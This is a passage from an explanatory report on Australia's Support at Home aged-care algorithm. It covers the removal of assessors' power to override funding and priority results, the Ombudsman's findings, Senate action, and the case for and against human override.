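Australia took the opposite approach in aged care, where assessors cannot change the results of the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for care that lets older people stay in their homes. One of the tool's algorithms assigns each person to one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority in the queue.

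An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), delegates must follow the method that the rules prescribe, which leaves them with hardly any real authority.

HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to be able to exercise clinical judgement over the results, but this ability was removed without public consultation when the programme launched. Senators learned at a hearing that the government had decided this in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that the government went against expert advice to get consistent results for thousands of people. The department defends standardisation as a way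 to share limited funding fairly.

A result that is one level too low can cost a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year in subsidies, depending on the level. GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program* (2026) lists yearly subsidies from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. At the top of the scale, a one-level mistake means four hours less care each week, public health professor Hal Swerissen estimates in SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated*.

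Priority can matter even more. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for funding at their approved level. The expected wait was one to two months for high priority and seven to eight months for standard priority, which covered three-quarters of the queue. John Wilson, a 91-year-old diagnosed with sepsis, was approved for level 7, worth about A$58,000 a year. The algorithm gave him a low priority, and his family was told to expect a ten-month wait. He died in late April, and SBS News reports that his funding came through three weeks later.

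By March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review of their results, compared with 178 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Officials had finished 606 of these reviews, and 132 people, or 22%, needed reassessing. Health Minister Mark Butler called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small", and it is small beside the 60,709 approvals in the March quarter alone. But a review typically takes 90 days, and many frail people will not ask for one, so a low count of changed decisions is weak evidence that the rest were right. Swerissen puts the algorithm's error rate at up to 1%, which he considers conservative. At 1%, about 600 results a quarter would be wrong.

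The Commonwealth Ombudsman published the results of an investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not explained publicly how answers turn into results. The department had also failed to act on two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission, on openness and on auditing automated decisions. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier law. According to UA.News, the department had also not checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, which bears on the case for override because an override depends on the assessor's judgement.

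The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong. But the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is "fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life. One of his ten recommendations was an override for results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

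The department merely "noted" that recommendation. Since the end of June, assessors have been able to get a case back if someone entered the information wrongly. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

The Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human override of the home care algorithm, although the governing Labor Party opposed it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite. In November, a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including immediately changing the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during the assessment (HeadTopics, *Senate Report Calls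 for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). The committee's inquiry will continue until November 2027, and its Labor members have reserved their comments until then.

### Consistency or override

The department's argument has some force. Money and places are limited, so an assessor who moves one client up the queue moves others back, and those people aren't there to object. Clients with persuasive relatives would probably gain the most. Green's evidence on judges who overrode risk scores more harshly for Black defendants suggests that discretion can make a system less fair.

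But an algorithm is consistent only in that it gives the same result to people who give the same answers on the form. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months (Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*). If the form doesn't capture how fast someone is declining, the algorithm treats them like a person whose condition is stable. The tool also combines 11 tests, each with its own errors, and repeats any mistake for everyone who gives the same answers.

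Removing override also removed a source of evidence about the tool. If assessors could record a different result, the department would know how often they disagree with the algorithm and in what kinds of case. It could still find out without changing anyone's funding. Two assessors could each write down the level they would choose for the same 1,000 randomly chosen people before seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors mostly agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the algorithm would be more likely to be wrong. If they disagreed with each other as much as with the algorithm, the department would have good evidence for its case.

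The department could limit the harm from bad overrides without forbidding them. It might require a written reason, audit a sample and look into any assessor who overrides far more often than colleagues. It could also cap the number of overrides. The department released 79,145 places in the March quarter, of which 792 went to urgent cases. Reserving 1% of places for assessors' overrides would have set aside about the same number, and others in the queue would have waited only slightly longer.

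The government's route for exceptional circumstances has the advantage over this that a small central team can treat unusual cases consistently, but it adds delay. Moving from standard to high priority shortens the expected wait by about six months. If the new route takes 90 days, as reviews typically do now, about half of that gain will be gone before anyone corrects the mistake.
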